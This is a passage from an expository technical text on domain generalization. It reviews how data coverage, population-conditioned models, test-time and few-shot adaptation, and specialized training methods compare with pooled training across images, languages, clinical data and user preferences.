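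In the third row, adding sketches of competing classes, which are ones the model could wrongly choose as its answer, lowered accuracy slightly, even though the model now had some experience with sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned a shortcut, that any sketch must belong to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. Replacing these sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy by 8.8 points, which supports this explanation. A medical dataset could create the same shortcut. If a new country contributes images of only two diseases, a model may learn to choose between those two whenever an image appears to come from there.

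Even training on varied styles did not enable models to recognize quick doodles of classes they had not seen as doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognized 50.7% of further doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes. Its internal features for doodles overlapped less with those for other styles, so what it had learned from paintings and photographs helped little. The experiments used base datasets of about 0.5 to 10 million images, far fewer than commercial models train on.

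### Where coverage is as good as generalization

If a model recognizes sketches, a user may not care that it learned to do so from millions of sketches in its training data. From this point of view, contamination spoils benchmarks but helps users, and the sensible response to an unfamiliar population is to add data from it to the training set.

Relying on broad pretraining data is reasonable for populations that are common on the web. But private data, such as a health agency's clinic records, are mostly not there. Broad pretraining also makes it harder to test how well a model generalizes to a new population. Holding out Ghanaian data during fine-tuning does not remove it from pretraining, and because many companies keep their training data secret, outsiders cannot check how much Ghanaian material the model was trained on. Broad data also does not resolve concept shift unless the model can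 tell which country a record comes from.

Large-scale pretraining on web data helps least for people who rarely appear in that data. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) notes that existing datasets overrepresent Western, English-speaking countries, and that web images of African countries often reflect Western perspectives rather than local ones.

Even very large datasets contain little text in some languages. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion image-text pairs, of which 35% were in English, 0.1% in Bengali and 0.001% in Maori. Their largest model, trained on all the pairs, found the right caption for an image 50% of the time in English, 43% in Bengali and under 1% in Maori.

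Training on 100 billion image-text pairs instead of 10 billion raised average accuracy by 2.8 points for seven languages with little data and by 1.3 points for the others. Increasing each of the seven to 1% of the training data improved their results further but made results slightly worse for the others. When Wang and colleagues cleaned the data in a common way, using CLIP to keep only the pairs whose image and text matched well, results improved on standard Western benchmarks but worsened on tests of cultural diversity.

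### Household income and region

The experiments on image styles do not show how broad data affect differences between human populations. Wang and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained models on 1, 10 or 100 billion distinct pairs, repeating the smaller sets so that every model processed 100 billion examples. They then tested object recognition on Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household items from homes with known incomes, and GeoDE, which contains photographs of common objects from six world regions. The table shows the results for the largest model, with gaps calculated before rounding.

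| Distinct pairs | Homes under $200 a month | Homes over $1,998 a month | Income gap | Africa | Europe | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.3% | 64.5% | 32.2 | 91.5% | 95.2% | 3.6 |
| 10 billion | 33.9% | 66.9% | 33.0 | 93.4% | 96.5% | 3.0 |
| 100 billion | 34.1% | 66.1% | 32.1 | 93.6% | 96.3% | 2.7 |

A hundred times as much distinct data narrowed the regional gap by about a quarter and left the income gap unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces disparities. The regional gap narrowed at all three model sizes they tried, but the income gap narrowed only for the smallest model, from 32.5 to 29.0 points, and widened slightly for the middle one. Their largest gains in cultural diversity came from a different task, guessing where a photograph was taken. The middle model's accuracy on that task rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when the training data grew from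 10 to 100 billion pairs, but its accuracy at recognizing the objects in Dollar Street fell by about a point.

Better models have not closed the income gap either. *STAMP* (2026), a study of how to predict accuracy on new data, found that the models it rated highly did better on homes at every income level, but the improvement was larger for richer homes.

Part of the gap comes from the labels. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, point out that Dollar Street labels a straw mat as "bed" and, in one home in Malawi, charcoal for cleaning teeth as "toothpaste". A model that doesn't recognize the charcoal as toothpaste hasn't made much of a mistake. The researchers estimate that 38% of labels don't match the object in the picture, though they relied on AI models to name the objects. When they described each object by its function, such as something that provides a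 place to sleep, the gap between richer and poorer homes narrowed by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for a newer model, SigLIP 2. However, CLIP found fewer of the right images overall with these descriptions.

Datasets also leave out some objects entirely, which is a separate problem. Nwatu and colleagues checked whether the classes of seven well-known datasets included 100 of the rarer objects in their collection, such as calabashes and earthen pots. ImageNet included 8 of them, GeoDE included none, and 34 were in none of the seven. GeoDE's small regional gap therefore shows that models recognize common objects nearly as well in Africa as in Europe, but it is little evidence of how well they recognize objects that are common only in some places.

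Language models show similar differences. In *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026), models consistently scored highest in Western European languages and much lower in South Asian and African languages with little data. But data coverage doesn't explain every gap between countries. *EuraGovExam* (2026) gave models images of civil service exam questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwan's and 31.3% on Japan's. Japanese is common on the web, and the two countries set different exams, so differences in the questions or their layout may explain much of the gap.

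### Adding culturally specific data

If general web data leave gaps, a developer can collect data to fill them. In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) did this with Wikidata, a public database of facts. They selected people, places, foods and other items connected with 42 countries, found photographs of them, and generated 22 million questions and answers in 39 languages. They used language models to make the wording more natural and other models to remove questions that didn't fit their image. They then trained an existing model, Pangea-7B, on a large sample of these questions, mixed with some of its original training data to preserve its general abilities.

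The resulting model, CulturalPangea, averaged 60.3% on seven multilingual benchmarks, compared with 55.3% for Pangea-7B. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from two of the benchmarks, one that tests naming what an image shows (up 15.1 points) and one that tests writing captions (up 7.2 points). Scores on three tests of cultural understanding rose by 1.6 to 3.6 points.

On ALM-Bench, a test of cultural knowledge about images, accuracy also rose in 17 languages that were not in the new data. The average gain was 3.3 points, almost as much as the 3.6 points in the main comparison on that test. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that asking about the same item in several languages helps the model connect those languages, so that it can use facts learned in one when answering in another.

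The gains were uneven, however. Scots Gaelic gained 11.1 points and Assamese 10.4, but Shona gained only 0.7 and Filipino 0.4. The two languages that gained most have close relatives in the new data, Irish and Bengali, so some of the benefit may depend on similarity to a covered language. Pangea-7B's earlier training may also have included the 17 languages, in which case the new data helped it use what it had already learned. The new training included 5 million multiple-choice questions, so practice with that format may account for part of the improvement.

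Wikidata tends to have more images and entries for richer countries such as Japan, so the new data partly reproduce the imbalance they are meant to correct. The data also consist mainly of facts, such as a person's occupation or religion. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that social norms and implicit values are poorly represented, and these are the topics on which people in different countries are most likely to disagree about the right answer.

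## Using information about the new population

When people in two countries disagree about the right answer, a model can't learn which answer to give from more data from other places. A developer can instead make the predictions depend on the population by replacing f(x) with f(x, m), where m is information about the population the model is serving.

| Information about the new population | Methods | When it reveals that the right answers have changed |
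|---|---|---|
| A written description | Adding the description to the input | When similar descriptions went with similar answers in the source populations |
| Unlabelled records | Marginal transfer learning, ARM, test-time adaptation | When the change also shows in the records |
| A few labelled records | Fine-tuning, MAML, in-context examples | Directly, but with sampling error |

Using labelled records from the target population turns domain generalization into few-shot learning, so the results are not comparable with those of methods that use no such records.

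### What the information is worth

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, calculated how much a classifier can gain from knowing m. Posterior drift is their term for concept shift that is large enough to change the best prediction for many records. With two possible labels, the best f(x, m) has a lower error rate than the best f(x) by exactly:

E[γ(X, M) · 1(f(X) ≠ f(X, M))]

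The margin γ is the probability of the more likely label minus the probability of the other label. The second factor is 1 where the two classifiers disagree and 0 where they agree. With more than two labels, the formula gives a lower bound.

In the earlier eyelid example, a child with pale eyelids has a 43% chance of being anaemic in one country and an 82% chance in the other. If a developer pools equal numbers of children from both, 67% of those with pale eyelids are anaemic, so the best single classifier labels them all anaemic. A classifier that is also given the country labels those in the first country healthy, which is right 57% of the time instead of 43%. Because 39% of the children with pale eyelids live there, the error rate for all children with pale eyelids falls from 33.3% to 27.8%. In the malaria example, the risk for a given record is 24% in one country and 40% in the other.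 Both are below 50%, so the best yes-or-no answer is "no" in either country, and knowing the country would improve the estimated risk but not the error rate.

Zhu and colleagues also give a simpler guarantee. The gain is at least γε/2 if the margin is at least γ everywhere and the best answer for the same record differs between two random draws of m with probability ε. For the children with pale eyelids, this means a gain of at least 3.4 points. Where one classifier can be right everywhere, as in PACS, the theory predicts no gain for a sufficiently flexible model. Adding a description of the picture's style raised accuracy on PACS from 95.0% to 95.4% with a small version of CLIP and left it at 98.6% with a large one.

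These results concern the best possible classifiers. A real classifier has to learn from the source populations how the answer depends on m, and six countries provide only six examples. The approach is more promising when the populations are individual patients, users or reviewers, because there can be thousands of them.

### Descriptions of people and countries

Zhu and colleagues improved accuracy most by giving the model descriptions of individuals. Their data were 59,235 sentences that 1,481 people had rated from very negative to very positive, often disagreeing about the same sentence. BERT, a small language model, predicted 49.1% of the ratings correctly from the sentence alone, and training it with IRM, CORAL or Group DRO did no better. When the input also included the rater's age, region, politics and nine other traits, accuracy rose to 90.5%.

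That figure probably overstates how much a description would help with a new person. Many combinations of twelve traits will fit only one rater, and Zhu and colleagues do not say that they excluded the test raters from training. The model may have learned how particular people rate and used their profiles to identify them.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to predict how people in 131 countries answered survey questions. The method picks traits that matter for the question, such as age and religion, and uses public statistics to form groups. A language model then writes several viewpoints for each group and predicts answers for each viewpoint, and the method averages these predictions. Across four models, the predicted distribution of answers was 11% to 36% closer to the real one than when the prompt named only the nationality.

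Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight, which helps explain this result and is also a reason to doubt that the simulated groups accurately reflect the people they represent.

### Unlabelled records

Marginal transfer learning, the method that Blanchard and colleagues introduced for blood samples, uses the distribution of a population's records as the description. It measures the similarity of two training examples as a product:

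K = k₁(P, P′) · k₂(x, x′)

The first factor compares the populations' distributions of records, and the second compares individual records. Predictions for a new patient's cells therefore rely mostly on similar cells from patients whose samples are similar overall.

Under label shift, unlabelled records can be enough to estimate how common a condition is in the new population. If 60% of anaemic children and 20% of healthy ones have pale eyelids in every country, a country where 28% of children have pale eyelids must have an anaemia rate of 20%, and one where 44% do must have a rate of 60%. A method that uses many records at once can learn how the share of children with pale eyelids relates to the anaemia rate.

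In 2021, Marvin Zhang and colleagues proposed adaptive risk minimization (ARM), which trains a neural network to use such a batch. One version works as follows.

1. Choose a source country and draw a batch of its records.
2. Pass each record, without its label, through a small context network, and average the outputs into a single vector c.
3. Predict the label of every record in the batch from the record and c.
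4. Compare the predictions with the true labels, and update both networks to reduce the loss.
5. In a new country, compute c from a batch of unlabelled records and predict as before, without changing any weights.

Training simulates deployment, as in MLDG, but here the model learns to adjust to each population instead of learning one prediction rule for all of them.

Product reviews provide a cleaner test than the sentiment ratings, because Zhu and colleagues tested on 1,334 reviewers who were not among the 1,252 in the training data. Reviewers differ in how many stars they give for similar words. Adding 20 of a reviewer's other reviews, without their ratings, raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% and the 10th-percentile reviewer's accuracy from 55.1% to 56.4%. These gains are somewhat larger than the spread between runs of pooled training (1.1 points for the average and 0.8 for the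 10th percentile). Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison on ten datasets in which methods that used unlabelled data often failed to beat pooled training.

Unlabelled records cannot reveal every concept shift. If two countries have the same distribution of records but different haemoglobin thresholds for anaemia, c is the same in both, and so are the predictions. Records can also differ for reasons unrelated to anaemia. If poor lighting makes eyelids look paler in the new country's clinics, a model that infers prevalence from paleness will overestimate prevalence and flag too many children.

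### Test-time adaptation

ARM prepares a model in advance to use unlabelled records. Test-time adaptation takes a finished model and changes its weights while it is in use. The standard method lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on each new batch:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c. A prediction of 70% anaemic and 30% healthy has an entropy of 0.61, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33, so the update makes the model more certain of whatever it already predicts. This helps if most of its predictions are right, but otherwise it strengthens the errors, and the next batch starts from a worse model.

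Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, observed this with CLIP on photographs badly degraded by noise, blur and similar effects. After entropy minimization, CLIP was right only 25.2% of the time, and most of its errors had a confidence above 95%. Their method averages CLIP's predictions with those of an image model trained without text, ignores the images it is least confident about when sharpening predictions, and rewards batches whose predictions cover many classes. It beat the best earlier CLIP-based method by 3.5% to 4.8% on three collections of degraded images.

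Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct label, so these tests contain no concept shift. The method also rewards the model for covering many classes, which pushes its average prediction towards equal shares for each class. This suits benchmarks where all classes are equally common, but it could do harm in a clinic. If 2% of patients have a disease, the reward would push the model towards diagnosing half of them.

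### Fine-tuning on 32 census records

Labelled records from the new population show directly whether the relation between record and label has changed. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much a few such records help, using 7,650 shifts in US census data. Each shift has one state for training, another for testing, and one of three prediction tasks: whether a person earns over $50,000, still lives at last year's address, or has public health insurance. They wrote each record out as sentences, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and trained a small neural network on 20,000 embeddings from the training state. They then fine-tuned that network on 32 labelled records from the test state.

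On the insurance task, fine-tuning raised the F1 score by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift. The researchers also compared the network with other methods, counting only pairs where the best method led by more than 1 point. Fine-tuning raised the share of these pairs on which the network was best from 45% to 56% for insurance and from 78% to 86% for addresses, but only from 85% to 86% for income.

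Descriptions of the population were less dependable. Adding Wikipedia text about each state's economy improved the fine-tuned network by 1.4 points on insurance but made it worse on addresses. Fine-tuning also did better than prompting GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, with 32 labelled records.

Fine-tuning required more than 32 labels in total, because Zeng and colleagues used another 32 target records, half positive and half negative, to choose settings. They did this even for the models they didn't fine-tune. For a condition that affects 5% of children, a developer would have to test about 320 children at random to find 16 positive cases. On two of the three tasks, splitting 64 labels evenly between fine-tuning and choosing settings clearly beat using all 64 to choose settings.

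### Five recordings of each word

A few labelled examples are essential when the new population has different labels, as when a voice assistant must recognize commands in a new language. *Does language matter for spoken word classification?* (Ziki, Beyers and van der Merwe, 2026) uses meta-learning to train a network for this. At each training step, the network receives five recordings of each of 25 words and converts them into vectors. The algorithm estimates the average and spread of each word's vectors, uses these to classify further recordings, and updates the network to reduce the errors. In a new language, the algorithm only has to estimate the averages and spreads from five recordings of each new word.

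The researchers tested the method on 39 languages, 35 of which were not in the training data. On average, a network trained on English alone came within 2% of the accuracy of one trained on English, German, French and Catalan, and no single-language network trailed the four-language one by more than 6% in any language. The four-language network was still significantly better than the English one in 29 languages, but it was also trained on more speech, about 427 hours of distinct recordings. The German, French and Catalan networks were each trained on less than half as much. The single-language networks also ranked roughly in order of their hours of data. Ziki and colleagues therefore suspect that the amount of speech matters more than the number of languages, although their experiment can't separate the two effects.

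Large multimodal models can use examples in the prompt without further training. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Small to Large*, developed a way to choose examples that match an image by class rather than by the look of a particular hospital or camera. Seven examples improved accuracy by 34.2% on a collection of tissue slides and by 16.9% on HAM10000. Because the comparison prompt had no examples, part of the gain may come from showing the model what the task is.

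### Preferences of new groups and users

A preference model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, and developers use such models to train chatbots. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced one that adapts to a new group using a few of its survey answers. During training, the model predicts some of one group's answers from the others, then does the same for another group. For a new group, the developer supplies a few answers as context and doesn't change the weights. The method beat the best alternatives by 7.1% on average for 22 US demographic groups and by 8.4% for 14 countries.

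Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, applied MAML with languages as the tasks, then fine-tuned the resulting language model on preference pairs from a new language. With only 100 pairs, this improved the win rate by up to 33.4% over the baselines. They also compared MAML with a control that omits its trial step. With 8,000 French pairs, a model with 7.1 billion parameters beat its untrained version 65.2% of the time after MAML and 56.9% after the control. With 40,000 pairs, the control did better, at 73.7% to MAML's 71.4%, and it also did better in Catalan and Romanian. Meta-learning is therefore most useful when target data are scarce.

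As in the spoken-word experiment, the choice of training languages mattered little. Models adapted to French about equally well whether they had trained on Romance languages or on distant ones such as Hindi and Arabic. But Lin and colleagues used a reward model instead of people to judge the answers, and their main dataset derives from a single set of English instructions. The data may therefore vary greatly in language but only slightly in what speakers prefer.

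Other methods adapt to individuals. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, score each answer with a weighted sum of two shared functions and adjust the two weights to a new user's choices. Meta-learning supplies the starting weights, and training emphasizes users whose choices are hard to predict, much as Group DRO does for groups. On PRISM, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, the method predicted 65.2% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for a single model that treats everyone alike. Fitting each user's weights without meta-learning gave 63.1%, worse than the single model, evidently because a handful of choices can mislead a model that relies on them too much.

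For the worst-served tenth of users, accuracy was about 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that is chance, because most users had only about three test conversations, and a few poor results are enough to put someone in the bottom tenth.

Two small studies tested personalization on real people. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the preferences of simulated users, with each user's earlier choices in the prompt. In a test with 50 people, participants preferred its answers to those of the original model 68% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from ordinary preference training, which beat the original model 72.4% of the time on simulated users, compared with 82.6% for the personalized method. The human study did not include ordinary preference training. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used 15 choices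 from each of 28 volunteers to model their tastes as sums of shared features. Its personalized answers beat those of GPT-4o 67% of the time (confidence interval 57% to 77%). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a similar model and needs a few dozen choices per person.

### The risk of stereotyping

Telling a model which group a person belongs to can make it worse for that person. If 60% of a country's people prefer one answer, a model that gives this answer to everyone there fails the other 40%. A model that ignored nationality might have served them better. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) trains a separate set of extra weights for each population, using only the direction of its average preference. The paper warns that matching countries' averages does not establish that the model is valid for individuals, and recommends using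 it to study groups and try out surveys before fieldwork.

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, object to relying on stored knowledge about named cultures. They argue that any combination of region, religion, age and other traits can form a culture, so no developer can list them all. They also cite evidence that when a prompt mentions a person's background, it is hard to tell whether a model's response reflects cultural knowledge or a spurious association. They want systems to notice when a culture is unfamiliar, keep the conversation going and learn quickly from it.

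Adapting to a person's own choices avoids assigning that person to a group, but Singh and colleagues warn that it could reinforce users' biases. They left questions about values out of their experiments for that reason, so their results provide little evidence about the disagreements for which population-specific answers are most controversial.

### Collecting local data instead

Instead of adapting a model with very little information about the new population, one can collect more. A health agency that can afford a few hundred blood tests would learn far more from them than from a better way of using 32. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in a new country. The 95% margin of error on that figure is about 14 points either way with 32 labelled records and 3.5 points with 500. If 5% of children have a condition, a random sample of 32 has a 19% chance of containing no cases.

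A developer also needs local labels to find out whether any of these methods has worked. Adapting to a description or to unlabelled records can make predictions worse, and the developer may not be able to tell from the records alone. Local labels can also be used for training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) starts with 100 to 500 preference pairs from the target population, trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, and uses it to label a much larger collection. Any errors the classifier learns from the small sample will carry over to the larger collection.

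Local data collection has limits too. Nobody can survey every combination of language, region and age, and a service with millions of users can't ask each of them for hundreds of labels. Until local data are plentiful, a model trained elsewhere remains a useful starting point, as in the intensive care study by Londschien and colleagues. The source of the local records also matters, because a sample from one hospital in the capital may represent a country's rural children no better than data from abroad.

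## Do special methods beat pooled training?

Researchers who propose a new method usually run the comparison with pooled training themselves. They choose the datasets and the network, and they may tune their own method more carefully than the pooled baseline. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods, including pooled training, under the same conditions in a shared software framework called DomainBed. No method clearly beat pooled training, and researchers who propose new methods have had to address that result since.

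### DomainBed

The first release covers seven image collections. PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet contain photographs, drawings and other pictures. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic, and the domains in Rotated MNIST are digits turned by different angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include variation from the search for settings. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

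Pooled training did much better than earlier results had suggested. On PACS it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published method that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz listed. They credit a larger network (ResNet-50), random changes to the training images and careful tuning. The score is about 18 points higher than pooled training reached with AlexNet in the original MLDG experiments, where MLDG improved on pooled training by less than 3 points.

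The study also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 trials. Source validation sets aside a fifth of each source domain and picks the settings that do best on those images. Leave-one-domain-out selection scores settings on held-out source domains, and oracle selection uses target data.

| Average accuracy, first release | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out selection | Oracle selection |
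|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup between domains | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beats pooled training by more than a point under any selection rule, and the four largest leads come mainly from Colored MNIST. Without that collection, MMD falls slightly behind pooled training under both leave-one-domain-out and oracle selection, IRM goes from 0.3 points ahead to 1.8 points behind under oracle selection, and MLDG's 0.4-point lead under leave-one-domain-out selection almost disappears. The other leads in the table are 0.2 points or less.

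### Why the selection rule matters

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% with source validation and 70.2% with oracle selection. The same change raised pooled training's accuracy only from 52.0% to 58.5%. IRM can evidently produce a better model than the one chosen by source validation.

The reason is that colour matches the label 80%, 90% and 10% of the time in the three domains, while shape matches it 75% of the time in all of them. Suppose the domain with 10% agreement is the target. On held-out images from the other two domains, a network that follows colour is right 85% of the time and one that follows shape 75% of the time. Whatever the training objective, choosing by source validation therefore favours the colour network over the shape network, even though the colour network will be right only 10% of the time in the target. When either of the other domains is the target, colour usually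 matches the label in one source and usually doesn't in the other, so even pooled training should learn to follow shape and score about 75%. The average over the three targets is then 53%, close to the 51.5% to 52.0% that all nine methods scored.

Leave-one-domain-out selection does not solve the problem, because colour also predicts the label well in the domains with 80% and 90% agreement. IRM scored only 36.3% under this rule. Selection, like training, requires an assumption about how the target resembles the sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

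A later release, from 2021, covers fourteen methods and has slightly different scores; pooled training on VLCS, for example, rose from 77.4% to 77.5%. It also lists a published result of 87.8% on PACS for a rival method, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim that pooled training leads only on average across collections, not on each one. Some newer methods have since beaten pooled training by more. On four of the collections, for instance, RC-ALIGN leads it by about 4 points and SWAD by about 3. But SWAD averages model weights and ignores domain labels, so its success is not evidence that those labels help.

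Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that these were the right datasets. They pointed out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few, and suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the protocol does not specify which pretrained weights a method may start from, although those weights can contain information about the target domain.

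### Poverty and land use

Shi and colleagues tested Fish on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts. Some WILDS tasks are closer to training on one population and deploying on another. In one, a model estimates household wealth from satellite images of countries absent from its training data, which would be useful to aid agencies because wealth surveys are expensive. In another, a model trained on images from before 2013 identifies buildings and land use in images from 2016 or later.

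A low score in a new country could mean that wealth is harder to estimate there. To rule this out, the WILDS team also trained models on a mixture that included data from the target countries or years and tested them on the same kind of target data. The difference between that score and the pooled score better measures how much the shift reduces performance.

| | Wealth in new countries (correlation) | Land use in later years (accuracy) |
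|---|---|---|
| Pooled training with some target data | 0.60 | 48.6% |
| Pooled training | 0.45 | 32.3% |
| CORAL | 0.44 | 31.7% |
| IRM | 0.43 | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 0.39 | 30.8% |

The wealth score is the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas, and the land-use score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions. Without target data, the correlation was 0.15 lower and the accuracy about 16 points lower. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO didn't narrow either gap. They scored below pooled training, but mostly by no more than the variation between runs, which is about 0.06 for wealth, so these results don't show that the methods do harm.

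The land-use task only partly tests domain generalization, because all five regions appear in the training data and only the years are new. Africa has far fewer images than the Americas. Group DRO did slightly worse than pooled training in the worst region, even though this setup should suit a method that trains for the worst-served group.

Poorly chosen settings are a less convincing explanation for the special methods' weak results in WILDS than in DomainBed, because WILDS chose them on validation domains separate from both the training and test domains. A developer with data from enough countries could do the same.

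### Hospitals

Accuracy drops more on the WILDS task of detecting tumours in tissue slides. Pooled training scored 93.2% on held-out image patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new hospital. Group DRO scored 68.4% there, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%, with a spread of 6 to 8 points between runs. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that, on the dataset behind this task, making features invariant across the training hospitals made them less useful at unseen hospitals, which could explain results like these. The paper suggests that keeping a rich set of features and concentrating on the classifier that uses them may work better.

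Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) provide fuller clinical evidence in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, which compares eight methods, including pooled training and MLDG. Their first task was to predict whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of the hospital stay. They trained on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast of the United States and tested on 10,827 patients from the South. Pooled training had an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.852 for a model trained only on Southern patients and 0.878 for one trained on all regions.

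Moving to the South did not reduce performance, so the methods had no loss to recover. MLDG scored 0.876 and the others between 0.856 and 0.873. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the invariance penalties, performance in the South got worse. Regions can have somewhat different patients without differing in ways that affect a model's performance.

There was a real loss in the second task. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford and tested them on X-rays from a hospital in Spain. They trained some networks to detect eight findings at once and others to detect only pneumonia. These are the AUCs when settings were chosen using data from the training hospitals.

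| | Eight findings | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Spanish hospital | 0.894 | 0.841 |
| Pooled training | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| V-REx | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| MLDG | 0.803 | 0.600 |

No special method recovered any of the 0.032 loss for the eight findings. For pneumonia, CORAL recovered 0.038 of the 0.123 loss. That gain would be valuable if it were reliable, but the pooled score varied by 0.053 between repetitions, and CORAL did not help with the eight findings. MLDG did much worse than pooled training on both tasks. The gap was larger than any between the two methods in DomainBed, so a method that does no harm on ordinary pictures can still reduce performance on X-rays.

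### Sentiment in English and Chinese

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video, sound and text. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares pooled training with eight specialized methods on six datasets. They trained 7,402 networks and chose all settings with source validation.

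Sentiment analysis is the task closest to a change of human population. A model receives the video, sound and transcript of a person speaking and classifies the speaker's attitude as positive or negative. Dong and colleagues used two English datasets and one Chinese dataset. They tested transfer from the two English datasets to the Chinese one, and from the Chinese dataset and one English dataset to the other English one. The table gives the average result alongside results for three other tasks from the benchmark. The last column shows what share of the gap between pooled training and a target-trained oracle the best method closed.

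| Task | Pooled training | Best special method | Oracle (trained on the target) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 65.63% | 66.60% | 75.22% | 10% |
| Motor faults at new speeds | 69.90% | 78.23% | 99.87% | 28% |
| Actions in a new kitchen | 59.78% | 64.87% | 71.05% | 45% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoon characters | 68.93% | 70.95% | 92.81% | 8% |

The gain on sentiment is less than a point. Four of the eight methods beat pooled training and four did worse, one by more than 5 points. MOOSA, the best method on average, gained 2.4 points on the Chinese clips and lost 0.5 on the English ones. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the target results also overstates the benefit, because a developer would have to pick one before seeing them.

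Culture, language and dataset change together in this experiment, so it can't show how much each contributes to the loss. Another result suggests that language matters. Dong and colleagues trained models on a single English dataset, then removed the text when testing them on the Chinese clips. Accuracy rose or stayed the same for all nine methods, including a rise from 62.80% to 65.86% for ordinary training. The words had apparently become a less reliable clue than faces and voices. Isolating the effect of culture would require clips in one language from several countries, recorded and labelled in the same way.

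Dong and colleagues call the gains from specialized methods marginal, which is fair for sentiment but understates some of the other results. MOOSA gained 8 points on motor faults, where the domains are different rotation speeds, and MBCD gained 5 points in the kitchens. Neither gain is dependable. MBCD came last on motor faults, and its lead in the kitchens shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers replaced the video and sound networks with transformers. On the actions of people, animals and cartoon characters, the best method's 2-point lead is about the size of the variation between runs.

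Adding source domains helped more than changing the method. With ordinary training, the score in the kitchens rose from 51.3% with one source to 59.8% with two, and the score on motor faults rose from 42.6% with one source to 69.9% with three. More sources also bring more data, so these gains don't come from diversity alone, but a developer who collects data in another country gets both the diversity and the data.

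### Activity recognition on phones

In a September 2026 study, Napoli and Borin trained models to recognize activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They tested the models either on whole datasets left out of training, which had different people, phones and recording procedures, or on a position of the phone on the body that was left out of training. They combined 13 training objectives with four networks, five ways of initializing them and four versions of the networks' internal structure, in 410,400 runs.

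No alternative objective used on its own was significantly better than pooled training in either set of tests, and several were significantly worse on new datasets. Fish, the only method in the study related to MLDG, was 1.8 points worse than pooled training on new datasets and 1.4 points better on new positions, averaged over every setting in the search.

Combinations of methods did better. The best combination on new datasets reached 70.5%, 2.9 points above plain pooled training, and the best on new positions reached 52.5%, a gain of 4.9 points. Both include ERM++, a more careful version of pooled training that trains the classifier first and averages the weights, and DDG, which changes the network so that its filters depend on the input. Neither uses an objective that matches features, simulates a new population or favours the worst-served one. These gains are somewhat optimistic because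 Napoli and Borin ranked the 260 combinations by their accuracy on the targets, although they chose each combination's settings on source data.

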